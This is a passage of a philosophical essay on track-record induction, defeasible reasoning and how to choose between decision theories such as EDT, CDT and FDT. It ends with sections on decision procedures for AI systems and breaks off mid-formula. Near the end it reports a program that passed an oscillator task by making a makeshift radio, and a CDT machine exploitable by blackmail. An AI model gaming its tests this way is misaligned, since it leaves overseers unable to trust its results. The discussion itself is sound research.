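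Suppose instead that the accounts show that another 90 customers used the rule and all of them lost. This gives us argument D, that most followers lost, so presumably the rule does badly. A and D have contradictory conclusions, so each attacks the other. If they were the only arguments, neither would stand, as with Jones and Smith. But B remains, and now nothing attacks it. B attacks A and so defends D, so B and D both stand.

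Suppose a sceptic argues that inferences from track records have mostly failed, so presumably they can't be trusted. Her argument is also an inference from a track record, so it attacks itself as well as A. If these are the only two arguments, the method gives an empty grounded extension, because nothing defends A. It seems wrong that an argument which undermines itself can discredit another one. Pollock notes that formal theories of defeasible reasoning often have trouble with self-defeating arguments.

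The graph also treats ten letters the same as a thousand. Pollock agrees that some reasons are stronger than others and that their strength should affect which conclusions stand, but he came to think his first attempt to include strength in his theory was mistaken.

### Could Bayesian updating do the same work?

Bayes' theorem already accounts for the strength of evidence, and it can reproduce the example. Suppose again that a good rule succeeds 60% of the time and a poor one 50%. If the newsletter prints every letter, the likelihood ratio is about 6.2, as it was for ten correct coin guesses. If it prints only happy letters and has many customers, the ratio is 1. When the accounts show that it left nobody out, the ratio returns to 6.2.

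Updating can also handle a suspicion that is too weak to count as a belief. Suppose we think there is only a 1% chance that the newsletter leaves out losers. The ratio is then

(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.6¹⁰) / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5¹⁰) = 0.01599 / 0.01097 = 1.46.

A 1% suspicion that the newsletter is leaving out losers removes most of the support, because an honest newsletter would rarely receive ten happy letters out of ten. If the rule is equally likely to be good or poor, the letters raise the probability that the newsletter is leaving out losers from 1% to about 74%.

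This is a problem for someone who lets the presumption stand until she believes there is a defeater. Pollock could reply that she has one, because most perfect sets of letters come from newsletters that leave out losers, and this undercuts the inference under his rule about narrower kinds. But she would discover where most perfect sets come from only by doing the Bayesian calculation.

One of Pollock's arguments against relying on Bayes' theorem for everything concerns a pollster who asks 100 people which of two products they prefer, and reports that 79 chose the first. If she is 99% sure of each answer she wrote down, and mistakes are independent, the probability that all 100 are correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Pollock thinks it absurd to conclude that she isn't justified in reporting the result. A Bayesian can reply that the exact figure may well be wrong, but that there is a 98% chance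 of at most three mistakes, which is accurate enough for a poll and for most track records.

Pollock's argument about memory is better. With 300 beliefs, there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, sets of beliefs on which the probability of any one belief might depend. He compares this with an estimate of 10⁷⁸ elementary particles in the universe. Bayesians avoid having to store so many probabilities by assuming that most beliefs are irrelevant to each other. But nobody checks all those assumptions, and they are defeasible, because a sensible person drops one when she finds a connection she had missed.

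A reader also can't update on a possibility she hasn't thought of. If it never occurred to her that newsletters might select their letters, her calculation has no term for it. Once it does, she must go back and decide how probable it was. The possibility can occur to her just because she thinks for longer, without any new information, and Pollock distinguishes this kind of defeat from the kind that new information causes. A defeasible reasoner can withdraw the conclusion at once, without assigning a probability to the new possibility.

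The calculation is worth doing if we know how often newsletters select their letters, because it shows that even a slight suspicion of selection can undermine a perfect record as evidence. For most track records nobody has such figures, and a made-up 1% would only give an appearance of precision. In those cases, knowing which defeaters to look for is more useful.

### Acting before all the defeaters are in

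Pollock explains why no reasoner who uses ordinary logic can always rule out every possible defeater before drawing a conclusion. Although a mechanical procedure can list all the truths of logic, given unlimited time, no procedure can list all the statements that aren't truths of logic. To be certain that a conclusion stands, a reasoner would at least have to establish that logic alone doesn't refute it, and for some conclusions she could wait forever. So she has to act on what she has reason to believe now, and accept that she will sometimes be wrong.

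In *Thinking about Acting* (2006), Pollock developed this into a theory of what an agent should do given her actual cognitive limitations, rather than what an ideal agent would do. The theory is a version of causal decision theory, but it uses objective probabilities, about which the agent forms beliefs, because he argues that subjective probabilities make no sense for realistic agents.

He also thinks that she should choose between plans rather than judge actions one at a time, and act as her plans require. But she can't just pick the plan with the highest expected value, because plans differ in scope and interfere with one another. In *Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents*, Pollock has in mind agents such as a rover exploring an unknown planet. Suppose the rover's current plans are worth 20 units in total. Photographing a crater would be worth 6 units on its own, and testing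 a rock would be worth 4. But driving to the crater uses power that the other plans need, so photographing it would raise the total to only 22. Testing the rock would raise it to 24, so the rover should do that instead.

Pollock calls this method *locally global planning* because the agent considers small plans but judges each by what it adds to her "master plan", everything she currently intends to do. She can presume that the values of separate plans add up and correct the sum when she finds a conflict like the one over power. There may be no best master plan, and real agents couldn't find one if it existed. She therefore looks for a good one and improves it when she can, which is why Pollock's *Plans And Decisions* (2005) treats decision-making as a process that never ends and has no precise target.

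This seems to describe realistically how a limited agent has to proceed, but it makes the theory harder to defend. Pollock can't argue that his method finds the best plan, since he denies that any feasible method does. He would have to show that agents who use it do better than agents who use a cruder one, such as a few rules of thumb. They might not, because a procedure that saves memory may still be so complicated that people often make mistakes following it. The method therefore needs a track record too, and that record would be open to the same seven defeaters.

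### Why some records support predictions and others don't

We have treated the inference from a track record as a general pattern that is good unless something defeats it. Norton (2021), in *The Material Theory of Induction*, denies that any such pattern is good everywhere. He compares two inferences:

- Some men are mortal, so all men are mortal.
- Some men are Greeks, so all men are Greeks.

The two inferences have the same form, but only the first is good, because members of a species tend to share properties like mortality but not properties like nationality. Norton, whose slogan is "All induction is local," holds that such facts about a subject are what *warrant* an inductive inference, meaning that they entitle us to move from the premises to the conclusion.

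Suppose that captains who follow the tide tables have avoided running aground, and that players who choose the number 7 in a fair lottery have won more often than chance would predict. Even if both track records are equally long and complete, only the captains' record is a reason to expect more success. The movements of the moon and sun explain why tide tables keep working, whereas past lottery draws have no influence on the next.

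Such facts can support a general conclusion from very little evidence. Marie Curie drew her conclusion about radium chloride from a few specks, the only sample then known. According to Norton, the fact about crystals that justified her conclusion was *Haüy's principle*, a result of nineteenth-century research on which properties of crystals carry over from one sample to another.

Norton also argues that repeated success isn't always evidence. Scientists usually value an experiment more if others can replicate it, but they have disregarded successful replications of experiments on whether prayer helps the sick, and failures to replicate in the case of the physicist Dayton Miller's experiments. In each case they relied on what else they knew about the subject. Norton takes the same view of Bayesian methods, which he accepts for tasks like matching DNA from blood samples but not as a default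 for every subject. In the newsletter example, the 60%, the 50% and the 1% would all have to come from knowledge of betting and newsletters.

We also need a reason to believe the facts about the subject. If we learned them by induction, we relied on further facts, and it isn't clear where this regress ends. Norton leaves the overall structure of inductive support to another volume. Pollock's view about stability suggests that the regress has to end in a presumption. To learn from experience that chairs keep their shape, you must recognise a chair as the one you saw before, and you do that partly by its shape. If your chair and desk swapped all their properties while you weren't looking, you would misidentify both. So Pollock concludes that we must presume stability before we have any evidence for it.

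Norton could answer that the presumption is useful only because our world happens to be fairly stable. That seems true, but it concerns why the presumption succeeds, while Pollock asks what someone may reasonably believe before she knows whether it will succeed. The disagreement matters less for a particular track record, because we usually know something about the subject and can ask why the rule should keep working.

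Decision theories are supposed to apply to every kind of choice, but a good record in one kind may not support relying on a theory in another. An insurer that maximises expected profit over thousands of small, independent policies may have an excellent record, and the law of large numbers explains why that record should continue while the risks stay independent. Someone deciding once whether to stake everything she owns can't rely on that explanation, and it has no bearing on whether to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem. If Norton is right, an inference from a record needs support from facts shared by one kind of problem, and choices in general don't share such facts. A decision theory would then need a separate track record in each kind of problem.

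## Choosing between normative commitments without going in a circle

To accept a decision theory is to make a normative commitment, which means accepting a rule about how one ought to choose or believe. An agent who treats this like any other choice will reason in a circle. She could estimate how well she would do with each theory and take the one with the best prospects, but she would need a rule for getting from the estimates to a choice, and a rule of that kind is what she is trying to choose.

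Suppose an agent is about to face Newcomb's two boxes, which a 90% accurate predictor filled yesterday. She can first take one of two pills. One will make her follow EDT for the day and take one box, and the other will make her follow CDT and take both. If she evaluates the pills by EDT, the EDT pill is worth $900,000 and the CDT pill $101,000. If she evaluates them by CDT, the CDT pill is worth $1,000 more whatever is in the opaque box. Each theory recommends its own pill, so she can't choose between the theories by asking which pill would be more successful. Both theories would recommend the EDT pill if the predictor had not yet made the forecast and would first look at which pill she had taken.

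### Velleman's argument and the pragmatist's answer

David Velleman made a general argument of this kind in his 1997 essay *Deciding How to Decide*. As Verbeek reports it, Velleman accepts that success matters when we choose an action or a plan, but denies that it matters when we choose a procedure for choosing. He holds that we discover the correct procedure by theoretical reasoning. If we treated it as a practical choice, we would need a procedure for making that choice, presumably the same one we were assessing. Showing that the procedure brings success would then beg the question, much as defending induction by its past success does.

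A pragmatist says she accepts a procedure because accepting it brings success. If someone asks why success is the right test, she has nothing to add. Verbeek points out that her answer begs the question only if accepting a procedure means believing that it is correct, and she denies that it does. He shares Velleman's intuition that we are looking for a truth when we choose a procedure, but he doesn't think the intuition refutes someone who lacks it.

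Another of Velleman's points seems harder for the pragmatist to answer. Almost any principle can support itself if we haven't defined success. For example, if success means making an effort to cooperate, then everyone who accepts and applies the principle of always cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma will be successful. The pragmatist will want to call this definition silly, but she has said that a principle needs only to bring success. To exclude it as a definition, she must specify a measure of success and defend that measure on other grounds. Even specifying money isn't enough, since the two pills' values are both in dollars.

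### The toxin puzzle

Accepting a procedure can also benefit you for reasons unrelated to the choices it recommends. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a millionaire will give you $1 million if you form a plan today to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow. The toxin will make you ill for a day or two. The money depends only on the plan, so by tomorrow you will have no reason to drink.

Verbeek compares three kinds of planner. A *sophisticated* planner foresees that she won't drink, so she can't form the plan. A *myopic* planner makes plans but drops them when her preferences change, and the millionaire knows her plans can't be relied on. Only a *resolute* planner, who carries out what she planned, gets the million.

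So resoluteness brings success, but partly because of the effect of *being* resolute. A pragmatist thinks this counts in its favour, since she wants both applying a procedure and accepting it to bring success. For the same reason, she would count it against utilitarianism if people who accepted it produced less happiness. Her critic replies that a theory may be correct even if believing it does harm, and that being rewarded for believing resoluteness is rational is no evidence that the belief is true.

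The critic is clearly right about a simple bribe, such as $1 million for anyone who sincerely believes CDT. The toxin puzzle is less clear, because the millionaire pays for a plan to act and doesn't care which theory leads to it. He is like Newcomb's predictor in this respect, so people who think one-boxers' riches show something about rationality may think the resolute planner's riches do too.

### Choosing and believing

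Verbeek tries to settle the dispute by comparing actions with beliefs. He calls careful investigation an *imperfect* procedure, neither necessary nor sufficient for true belief, because a careless investigator can reach the truth and a careful one can reach a false conclusion. If rational choice relates to success as rational belief relates to truth, then rational choice is also imperfect, and a rational plan can fail.

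David Gauthier denied that beliefs and actions are alike. A Russian under Stalin might have been better off believing everything the Communist Party claimed, and could have known this while knowing that the evidence was against those claims. This can't happen with actions. Someone may be better off for buying an overpriced lottery ticket that wins, but if she knew in advance that it would win, buying it wouldn't be irrational.

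Verbeek replies that Gauthier should have compared success in action with truth in belief, rather than with the benefits of believing. Galileo might have reached a true belief about falling bodies by ignoring the scientific method, but once he could recognise that it was true, the method would have supported it. In both action and belief, if you can see that a step will achieve what the rules aim at, the rules already allow it. Verbeek concludes that success is neither necessary nor sufficient for a procedure to be rational, but a justified belief that it will succeed is necessary.

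The comparison between choosing and believing shows that a rational procedure can fail on a particular occasion, but it doesn't clearly rule out judging procedures by their long-run success. One common reason for trusting careful investigation is that it leads to the truth more often than guessing does. If choosing is like believing, a decision procedure that usually succeeds could deserve our trust for the same reason.

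### The same preferences but different plans

Verbeek also argues from cases. The agent we met earlier can take B now or wait and choose between A and C. With all three available she likes A best, but once B is gone she prefers C to A. Resolute choice looked best because it gets her A. Verbeek describes three people who fit this pattern and thinks each should plan differently.

One of them wants to keep her largest possible regret small. Her regret in a single choice is the difference between what she gets and the most she could have got from the available options. Her options are lotteries whose payoffs depend on which of three events happens, and she has no idea how likely each event is.

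| Option | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Largest regret with A, B and C available | Largest regret with only A and C available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5 | $2 | $10 | $8 | $8 |
| B | $10 | $5 | $1 | $9 | – |
| C | $0 | $10 | $4 | $10 | $6 |

She prefers A at first, but would switch to C once B was gone. Verbeek thinks she should be resolute, because someone who cares about regret should still count B among the things she could have had.

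The second person can try an addictive drug. He would most like to try it once and stop, but he knows that after trying it he would want to continue. He should be sophisticated and abstain. The third, an example from Gauthier, is Mark, a boy who finds girls disgusting and foresees with horror that in a year or so he will like them. He could prevent this by enrolling in an all-male military boarding school. Verbeek thinks he should be myopic and let his preferences change.

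Verbeek's verdicts are plausible, and they show that we can't infer the right procedure from someone's ranking of the options, but they don't show that success is irrelevant. A pragmatist could say that Mark will have a better life if he stays at home, and that this is a better measure of success than what Mark wants at eleven. Verbeek admits that he can't test whether success is necessary in these cases, because no one can describe them fully without implying which outcome is best.

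He therefore ends by suggesting, in what he calls speculation, that we could justify a theory of choice by how well it coheres with everything else we accept, instead of resting it on the single foundation that rationality makes life go better. Success would then be one consideration among many. On this *coherentist* view, we could still choose between EDT and CDT despite the pills, because we could also ask how each theory fits with our views about causes, evidence and particular cases.

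### What "winning" could mean

Many people who discuss decision theory online are less cautious than Verbeek and say we should adopt whatever theory wins. In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) reply that no available meaning of "winning" settles much without further assumptions.

It could mean avoiding *dominated strategies*, courses of action certain to turn out worse than some alternative. The money pump is one example. Arguments of this kind show that an agent must act *as if* she had some definite set of probabilities and utilities. They don't show which ones, or that she has to calculate with them. If one person thinks a ticket that pays $100 has a 10% chance of winning and another thinks 0.5%, they will pay very different prices for it, but both can avoid any series of trades that is bound to lose.

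The agent doesn't even need a definite probability. Suppose she thinks only that the chance is between 0.5% and 10%, so that the ticket is worth between 50 cents and $10. She considers an option permissible unless some other option is better on every probability in her range. This rule allows her to buy the ticket for $2 and later sell it for $1, a certain loss of $1. When a reader raised this danger in the discussion of the essay, the reply was that she must also reject any plan that was worse, on every probability in her range, than another plan she could have followed from the start. She then avoids the sure loss without settling on a probability. So she can't decide whether to have precise probabilities just by aiming to avoid sure losses.

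"Winning" could also mean that one's results eventually approach the best possible, as in the regret guarantees for learning from several rules. Clifton and DiGiovanni object that this requires many attempts and no irreversible mistakes. It also requires the learner to see her results. Both authors work on AI safety and care about outcomes such as whether an intervention on an advanced AI system prevents a catastrophe. Nobody has observed such outcomes, only things that may or may not be related to them.

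Performing well could also mean having worked well in the past. Going with your gut may be a good way to judge people but a bad way to pick stocks, and we think so because we have some idea why it works in one case and not the other. If our only reason to accept that idea were its past success, we would need another idea about why *that* success will continue, and so on. Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that we have to rely at some point on principles we accept for reasons other than performance. One example is Occam's razor, the principle that we should give less weight to more complicated hypotheses.

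One reader objected that nobody thinks avoiding dominated strategies is enough to tell us what to do. The reply was that people often defend norms of rationality by arguing from sure losses, though the essay should have cited examples. Another reader said that "winning" is loose enough to include fitting the evidence or taking good advice, and the reply was that this looseness is the problem.

A third objection, closer to FDT, is that we should ask which situations will come about, not just which act is better in each, and a payoff table leaves this out. With transparent boxes, for example, an agent disposed to take only one box is more likely to see the million. But two-boxers already grant that this disposition makes agents richer. They deny only that it makes the act rational, and calling one-boxing "winning" doesn't show that they are wrong.

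The most interesting objection to using further principles to choose among the remaining options is that they can lead someone to choose an option they rank below one she has already ruled out. Suppose an adviser can say nothing about a charity, recommend it at once, or read a report and recommend the charity only if the report is favourable. Reading the report is better than saying nothing on every probability she takes seriously, but neither is clearly better or worse than recommending the charity at once. Her further principle ranks saying nothing first, recommending at once second and reading the report last. She rules out saying nothing because reading the report beats it, and so recommends the charity at once, although her principle ranks that below saying nothing and she has no other reason to think it better. The reply was that it isn't obvious what less strange alternative she has.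 That may be true, but the example still shows that principles unrelated to performance bring difficulties of their own.

Clifton and DiGiovanni seem right that "choose the theory that wins" can't settle the dispute between EDT and CDT. But they go too far, at least outside their own field, in saying that winning offers very little guidance. The regret guarantees rule out a great deal for someone who makes similar choices every week and soon sees the results.

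### Going back and forth between cases and principles

If success alone can't settle which normative commitments to adopt, we might use the method philosophers call *reflective equilibrium*. We start with verdicts on particular cases and principles that look plausible in themselves. Where they conflict, we revise whichever we are less confident of, until they fit together. Verbeek's coherentism would probably work in much the same way.

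Someone might be confident that Susan should smoke in the smoking lesion case and that a player should cooperate with her psychological twin. CDT supports only the first verdict, and EDT, on the usual reading, supports only the second. FDT supports both, so it looks like the theory for this person to accept, unless they dislike its verdicts in other cases, such as those about paying blackmailers.

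DiGiovanni, in *How to not do decision theory backwards*, thinks this method reverses the proper order of reasoning. He imagines a friend at a casino deciding whether to play a dice game. The rules are too complicated for him to work out the odds, but it seems obvious to him that he should play, so he concludes that he should assign a higher probability to winning. The friend should have used his probabilities to decide whether to play. A verdict that you should do something is a claim that you have good reasons to do it, so the verdict can't be one of those reasons.

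DiGiovanni would still use verdicts to find reasons. The verdict about Susan suggests that decisions are not about getting good news. The verdict about the twin seems to rest on the guarantee that he will cooperate if you do, which sounds like getting good news. A defender of FDT can say that you *are* your decision procedure, and that your choice settles what the twin does. But then we should ask whether people are procedures, and not accept the idea because it yields the verdict we wanted.

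One reply is that a strong intuition about a case may reflect good reasons that we can't yet put into words. DiGiovanni answers that this is a claim about how reliable intuitions are, and that we have little evidence for it. We often find the obvious reasons behind an intuition soon after we have it. We have much less experience of finding reasons that took years to articulate, so we lack the track record needed to say how often a lasting intuition turned out to have good reasons behind it.

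He doesn't ask the same of intuitions about reasons, because he thinks they express what we find compelling and don't predict anything. This seems too easy. One of his examples of a compelling reason is that if A would certainly cause better consequences than B, you should prefer A. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes would certainly cause you to have $1,000 more than taking one, so this reason favours two-boxing. Someone may find the reason obvious until she sees what follows from it, and then doubt it. She has learned something about what she had accepted, unlike the friend at the casino.

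Reflective equilibrium therefore has a good answer to the charge that it is backwards, but it may not lead everyone to the same decision theory. Nozick found people almost evenly divided over Newcomb's problem. If a one-boxer and a two-boxer each adjust their principles to fit their verdict, both may reach an equilibrium without either being shown wrong. A reader of DiGiovanni's essay also concluded that if these equilibria are what justifies a decision theory, there may be no fact about which theory is correct.

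### Ranking the commitments

Someone who accepts several principles can also keep them all and decide which should give way when they conflict. In *Reasons as Defaults*, the philosopher John Horty treats reasons as default rules, some of which rank above others.

Earlier systems left the ranking to whoever programmed them, or just put more specific rules first. Gerhard Brewka argued in *Reasoning About Priorities in Default Logic* that realistic applications need a way to reason about the ranking itself. Horty includes such reasoning, so a rule's conclusion may be that one rule ranks above another. Roughly, a set of rules is *stable* if it contains exactly the rules that pass these tests when we accept the conclusions of the whole set:

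1. We accept the rule's premise.
2. Nothing we accept contradicts its conclusion.
3. No higher-ranked rule whose premise we accept supports a contrary conclusion.

We can write the dispute about Newcomb's problem as five rules:

- E: Taking one box would be the best news, so take one box.
- C: Taking both boxes earns $1,000 more whatever the opaque box holds, so take both.
- S: One-boxers end up richer, so E ranks above C.
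- F: What was in the opaque box matters more than who ended up richer, so C ranks above E.
- G: A comparison between people with unequal opportunities is unreliable, so F ranks above S.

Adding them gradually has these results:

| Rules we accept | Stable sets | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| E, C | E alone, or C alone | Either |
| E, C, S | E and S | One box |
| E, C, S, F | E and S, or C and F | Either |
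| E, C, S, F, G | C, F and G | Both boxes |

In the second row, success is a reason to trust one theory more than another, and it settles which to trust more because there is no opposing reason. Rule G then stops success from counting as such a reason, although one-boxers still get richer. Nobody has to prove in advance whether success is the ultimate test, because the ranking is as defeasible as everything else.

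A one-boxer will not accept G as it stands. She may say that people have equal opportunities if they have the same evidence, and add a rule that puts S above F. We would then need a reason to rank her new rule above or below G. We can't get that reason from the logic, which only determines what follows from the rules we accept.

It doesn't exclude circles either. Suppose we start with only E and C, and add that whoever takes one box should rank E higher and whoever takes both should rank C higher. There are again two stable sets, each containing the reason for its own ranking, just as each theory recommended its own pill. There may also be no stable set, as with a rule that tells us to disregard all rules about rankings, including itself. Using the rule would require us to disregard it, but then we would have no reason left not to use it. Horty's 2012 book, *Reasons as defaults*, has separate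 sections on theories with several stable sets and on theories with none.

Horty and Shyam Nair acknowledge in *The Logic of Reasons* that existing work, including Horty's own, gives an inadequate or incomplete account of how reasons are ranked. The method is still useful for locating a disagreement. In this example, both sides can accept E, C and S but disagree about what makes a comparison fair.

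### Hedging between decision theories

Someone who is unsure which decision theory is correct may still have to choose between one box and two. She could act on the theory she thinks is most likely to be correct, or she could also consider how much is at stake according to each theory. *The Evidentialist's Wager*, by MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, argues for taking the stakes into account.

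With a 90% accurate predictor, one-boxing is better than two-boxing on EDT by $900,000 − $101,000 = $799,000. On CDT, two-boxing is better by $1,000. Let *p* be her credence in EDT, meaning how confident she is that it is correct, and suppose that CDT is the only alternative. If she weights each difference by her credence, she should take one box when

p × $799,000 > (1 − p) × $1,000.

Adding p × $1,000 to both sides gives

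p × $800,000 > $1,000,

so *p* must be greater than 1/800. Someone who is 99% sure that CDT is correct should therefore still take one box. The threshold depends on the predictor. If it is right only 51% of the time, she needs a credence of more than 1 in 20.

MacAskill and colleagues defend hedging with two cases. The predictor is now 99% accurate, and the opaque box again holds either $1 million or nothing.

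- If the transparent box is empty, then on CDT it makes no difference whether she takes one box or two, but on EDT taking one is better by $980,000. Taking one box costs her nothing on either theory.
- If the transparent box holds $980,000, both choices are worth $990,000 on EDT, but on CDT taking both is better by $980,000. Taking both costs her nothing on either theory.

If she is unsure which theory is correct, she should surely take one box in the first case and both in the second. But CDT makes her indifferent in the first case and EDT makes her indifferent in the second, so neither theory requires both choices.

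They also imagine a book from the year 10,000 that proves which decision theory is correct. The boxes now hold doses of a medicine. The transparent box holds one dose that will save a life, and the opaque box holds ten doses if the predictor forecast one-boxing and none otherwise. It would be reckless not to pay $5 to read the book before choosing. But if CDT is correct, she should take both boxes, and if EDT is correct, she should take only the opaque box. In either case she should save the $5. Buying the book makes sense only if what she ought to do can depend on her uncertainty about which theory is correct.

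The wager gets stronger if she cares about other people. Suppose many others face similar choices and tend to choose as she does. On EDT, her one-boxing is evidence that they will save more lives too, while on CDT their choices are irrelevant to hers because she can't influence them. If we count only her own case and the predictor is 99% accurate, one-boxing is better by 8.8 lives on EDT, and two-boxing is better by one life on CDT. At a 1% credence in EDT, the wager then favours two-boxing. It favours one-boxing if there are more than 1,025 others who are each one percentage point more likely to one-box when she does. MacAskill and colleagues think there could easily be that many, given how many people may live in the future, but they admit that this is open to dispute.

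### Objections to hedging

Hedging requires us to compare what is at stake on different theories, which is notoriously difficult in ethics. If someone is unsure whether it is permissible to kill one person to save five, there is no obvious way to weigh breaking a moral rule against four extra deaths. MacAskill and colleagues reply that EDT and CDT are much easier to compare because they disagree only about which probabilities to use, so a dollar or a life can have the same value in both calculations.

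One could object that this method of comparison favours EDT, since other people's similar choices raise the stakes only for EDT. But such choices can also lower the stakes for EDT. Suppose an agent can win money for a good charity, $10,000 from the transparent box and perhaps $20,000 from the opaque one. Her evil twin faces the same problem with half the money, always chooses as she does, and gives his winnings to a cause that does as much harm per dollar as her charity does good. On EDT, taking one box would be better by $9,600 without the twin, but with him it is better by only $4,800. On CDT, taking both boxes is better by $10,000 in either case.

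The reply works for EDT and CDT, and probably for FDT. It is less helpful if she is also unsure whether to maximise expected value at all. Someone who wants to minimise her largest regret, like Verbeek's agent, doesn't use probabilities, so giving dollars the same value in each theory isn't enough to put her theory on the same scale as the others.

Hedging also lets a theory dominate our choices if it implies that enough is at stake. With $1 billion in the opaque box instead of $1 million, a credence of a little over 1 in 800,000 in EDT is enough to favour one-boxing. MacAskill and colleagues argue that if the universe contains infinitely many people who choose as she does, any credence above zero is enough, on one leading way of comparing infinite amounts of value. They present this as an extension of the wager, but it could equally be a reason to doubt the wager. It seems wrong for a theory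 she considers almost certainly false to determine what she does, and Kosonen's coin toss raised the same worry about tiny probabilities of vast value.

We could avoid this by giving EDT no credence at all. In the discussion *If we can find a problem where EDT clearly and irrevocably gives the wrong answer*, one participant proposes this and offers a blackmail case. You fear that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. You get a letter asking for $1,000 from a reliable predictor, who sends it only if you have no termites and will pay, or have termites and won't. According to EDT, you should pay, because paying is evidence that you have no termites, even though it does nothing to get rid of them. Another participant replies that such a strict standard might leave no theory that deserves any credence. This seems right even if we restrict the test to fair problems, since one-boxers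 find CDT's answer to Newcomb's problem just as clearly wrong.

The remaining difficulty is that hedging is itself a normative commitment. If she can be unsure about decision theories, she can also be unsure how to act when she is unsure about them. *My Favourite Theory*, for example, tells her to follow whichever theory she has most credence in. Suppose her credence in EDT is 10%. By the hedging calculation, one-boxing is better by

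0.1 × $799,000 − 0.9 × $1,000 = $79,000,

while on My Favourite Theory she should follow CDT and take both boxes. If she is 60% confident in My Favourite Theory and 40% confident in hedging, she needs yet another rule to choose between those two. If she weighs up the stakes again, she will take one box. If she goes with her favourite again, she will take both.

MacAskill and colleagues regard this regress as a major challenge and assume for the sake of argument that it can be stopped. They also find it unclear what kind of "ought" they mean when they say that she ought to hedge. If CDT is correct, she rationally ought to take both boxes, so it is puzzling what it means to add that, given her uncertainty, she rationally ought to take one.

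In practice, she could stop when another level would no longer change her choice. If every rule she takes seriously for combining theories gives weight to the stakes, the rules may all favour one-boxing, and she needn't choose between them. But someone who prefers My Favourite Theory at every level will keep taking both boxes however high she goes, and the hedger can't persuade her by pointing to the stakes, because she doesn't think they should count.

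## Choosing and testing a decision procedure for an AI system

Someone building a machine that makes decisions can't wait for philosophers to agree on a decision theory, and may not need them to. A *criterion of rightness* is an account of what makes a decision rational, while a *decision procedure* is the process an agent follows to make one. People can accept a criterion without using it as a procedure. For example, utilitarians think the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, but many advise against calculating how much each act would produce, because the calculation takes time and effort and other people react badly to those who reason that way.

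CDT can be understood either way, as a claim about which decisions are rational or as a calculation to carry out whenever one decides.

### A one-boxing machine built for causal reasons

Suppose an engineer accepts CDT as a criterion and is building a machine that will face Newcomb's boxes. The predictor will read the machine's program before filling the opaque box. Her choice of program causes the forecast, so by CDT she should build a one-boxer. She can consistently hold that the machine acts irrationally when it leaves the $1,000 behind.

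Some people sympathetic to CDT hold this view and conclude that the philosophical dispute matters little for AI design. A rival criterion counts an act as rational if it comes from whichever procedure would earn the most over the agent's lifetime. An engineer who accepts that criterion will build a one-boxer, just as the CDT engineer will. Both engineers will also build twins that cooperate with each other in a prisoner's dilemma.

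Defenders of FDT reply that it counts against a theory if its followers would do better, by the theory's own standard, to stop following it. Causal decision theorists answer that philosophers don't usually think this flaw refutes utilitarianism, so it shouldn't refute CDT. They also object that under the rival criterion, an agent who can see the money in both boxes should leave the $1,000 behind. Both sides rely mostly on intuition to judge which flaw is worse.

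CDT and FDT can also disagree about which machine to build. Suppose the predictor made its forecast last year by studying the company's plans. Nothing the engineer does now can change the forecast, so under CDT she should build a two-boxer. A follower of FDT may still build a one-boxer if the predictor accurately worked out how the machine would reason.

### Could the machine correct its own decision theory?

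*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) argues that this gap could be dangerous. It claims that a machine that starts with CDT will only partly improve its own way of deciding. This answers the objection that programmers can leave decision theory to the machine because an intelligent system has reason to improve how it decides.

They imagine a machine that will soon play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Before the copying, a machine that follows CDT will reprogram itself to cooperate, because this causes its copy to cooperate too. If it can reprogram itself only after the copying, it will leave its program alone, because changing one program no longer affects the other. Its goals are the same at both times, but it reaches opposite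 conclusions about how to pursue them.

A blackmailer could exploit this. Suppose a researcher has a copy of a wealthy machine's original program and can predict perfectly what the machine will do. The researcher can release a virus that will cost the researcher and the machine $150 million each unless the machine pays the researcher $100 million, but will release it only if the prediction is that the machine will pay. The machine knows all this and could still modify itself so that it never pays.

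If the machine follows CDT, it will decline to make itself unable to pay. The researcher predicts its behavior from its original program, which no modification now can change. If the virus is coming anyway, a machine that can pay loses $100 million, compared with $150 million for one that can't. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that the machine might even spend $49 million to avoid the modification. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus, but would never have threatened a machine that would have modified itself.

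They conclude that we first need an *idealized* theory, one that specifies precisely which decision is best in any situation, even if no computer could ever run it. They don't consider good test results enough, because a system can pass its tests in a way nobody expected. In one experiment, researchers asked a program that improves circuit designs by trial and error to make a circuit that oscillates. The program was working on a real circuit board, and it turned the board's tracks into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. It would have produced an ordinary oscillator if the board had been simulated.

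The radio shows that tests can mislead, but it is less clear that an idealized theory would have helped. The researchers knew what an oscillator was, but they didn't know everything the equipment could do. Soares and Fallenstein also admit that nobody has a satisfactory idealized theory, because nobody can yet state precisely what would happen if a deterministic program gave an output that it doesn't give. Defenders of FDT sometimes describe the aim more modestly, as clearing up confusion about what good decision-making is, and don't expect engineers to write the finished theory into a machine.

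### What a machine learns from rewards

Engineers often don't write a decision theory into a machine. In *reinforcement learning*, the machine tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and learns to choose actions that have earned higher rewards. The decision theory it ends up following depends on how it learns and who sets the rewards.

Oesterheld (2019) studies a machine whose overseer scores its actions by calculating their expected utility. The machine and the overseer each have a decision theory, and which one describes the machine's behaviour depends on the situation. For example, suppose that in Newcomb's problem an overseer who accepts CDT knows only which boxes the machine took. Two-boxing will always get the higher score, so a machine that chooses actions to maximise its score will learn to two-box, even if it uses EDT to choose them.

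If the rewards are the actual winnings, what the machine learns depends largely on what the predictor predicts. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the machine's *action* with some fixed accuracy. One-boxing then earns far more on average, so the machine learns to one-box. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reported an early experiment of this kind, in which simple learners settled on the choice with the highest expected utility in both Newcomb's problem and a prisoner's dilemma.

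In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues consider a predictor that knows the machine's *policy*, the probability that it takes each action, but can't foresee which action it will take on a given occasion. They think this is more realistic for AI, since someone who reads a program may learn its probabilities without knowing which random numbers it will draw.

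In their version, the opaque box is worth 10 when it is full and the transparent box always contains 5. Let *p* be the probability that the machine one-boxes. The predictor fills the opaque box with probability *p*, so the average rewards are

one-boxing: 10p

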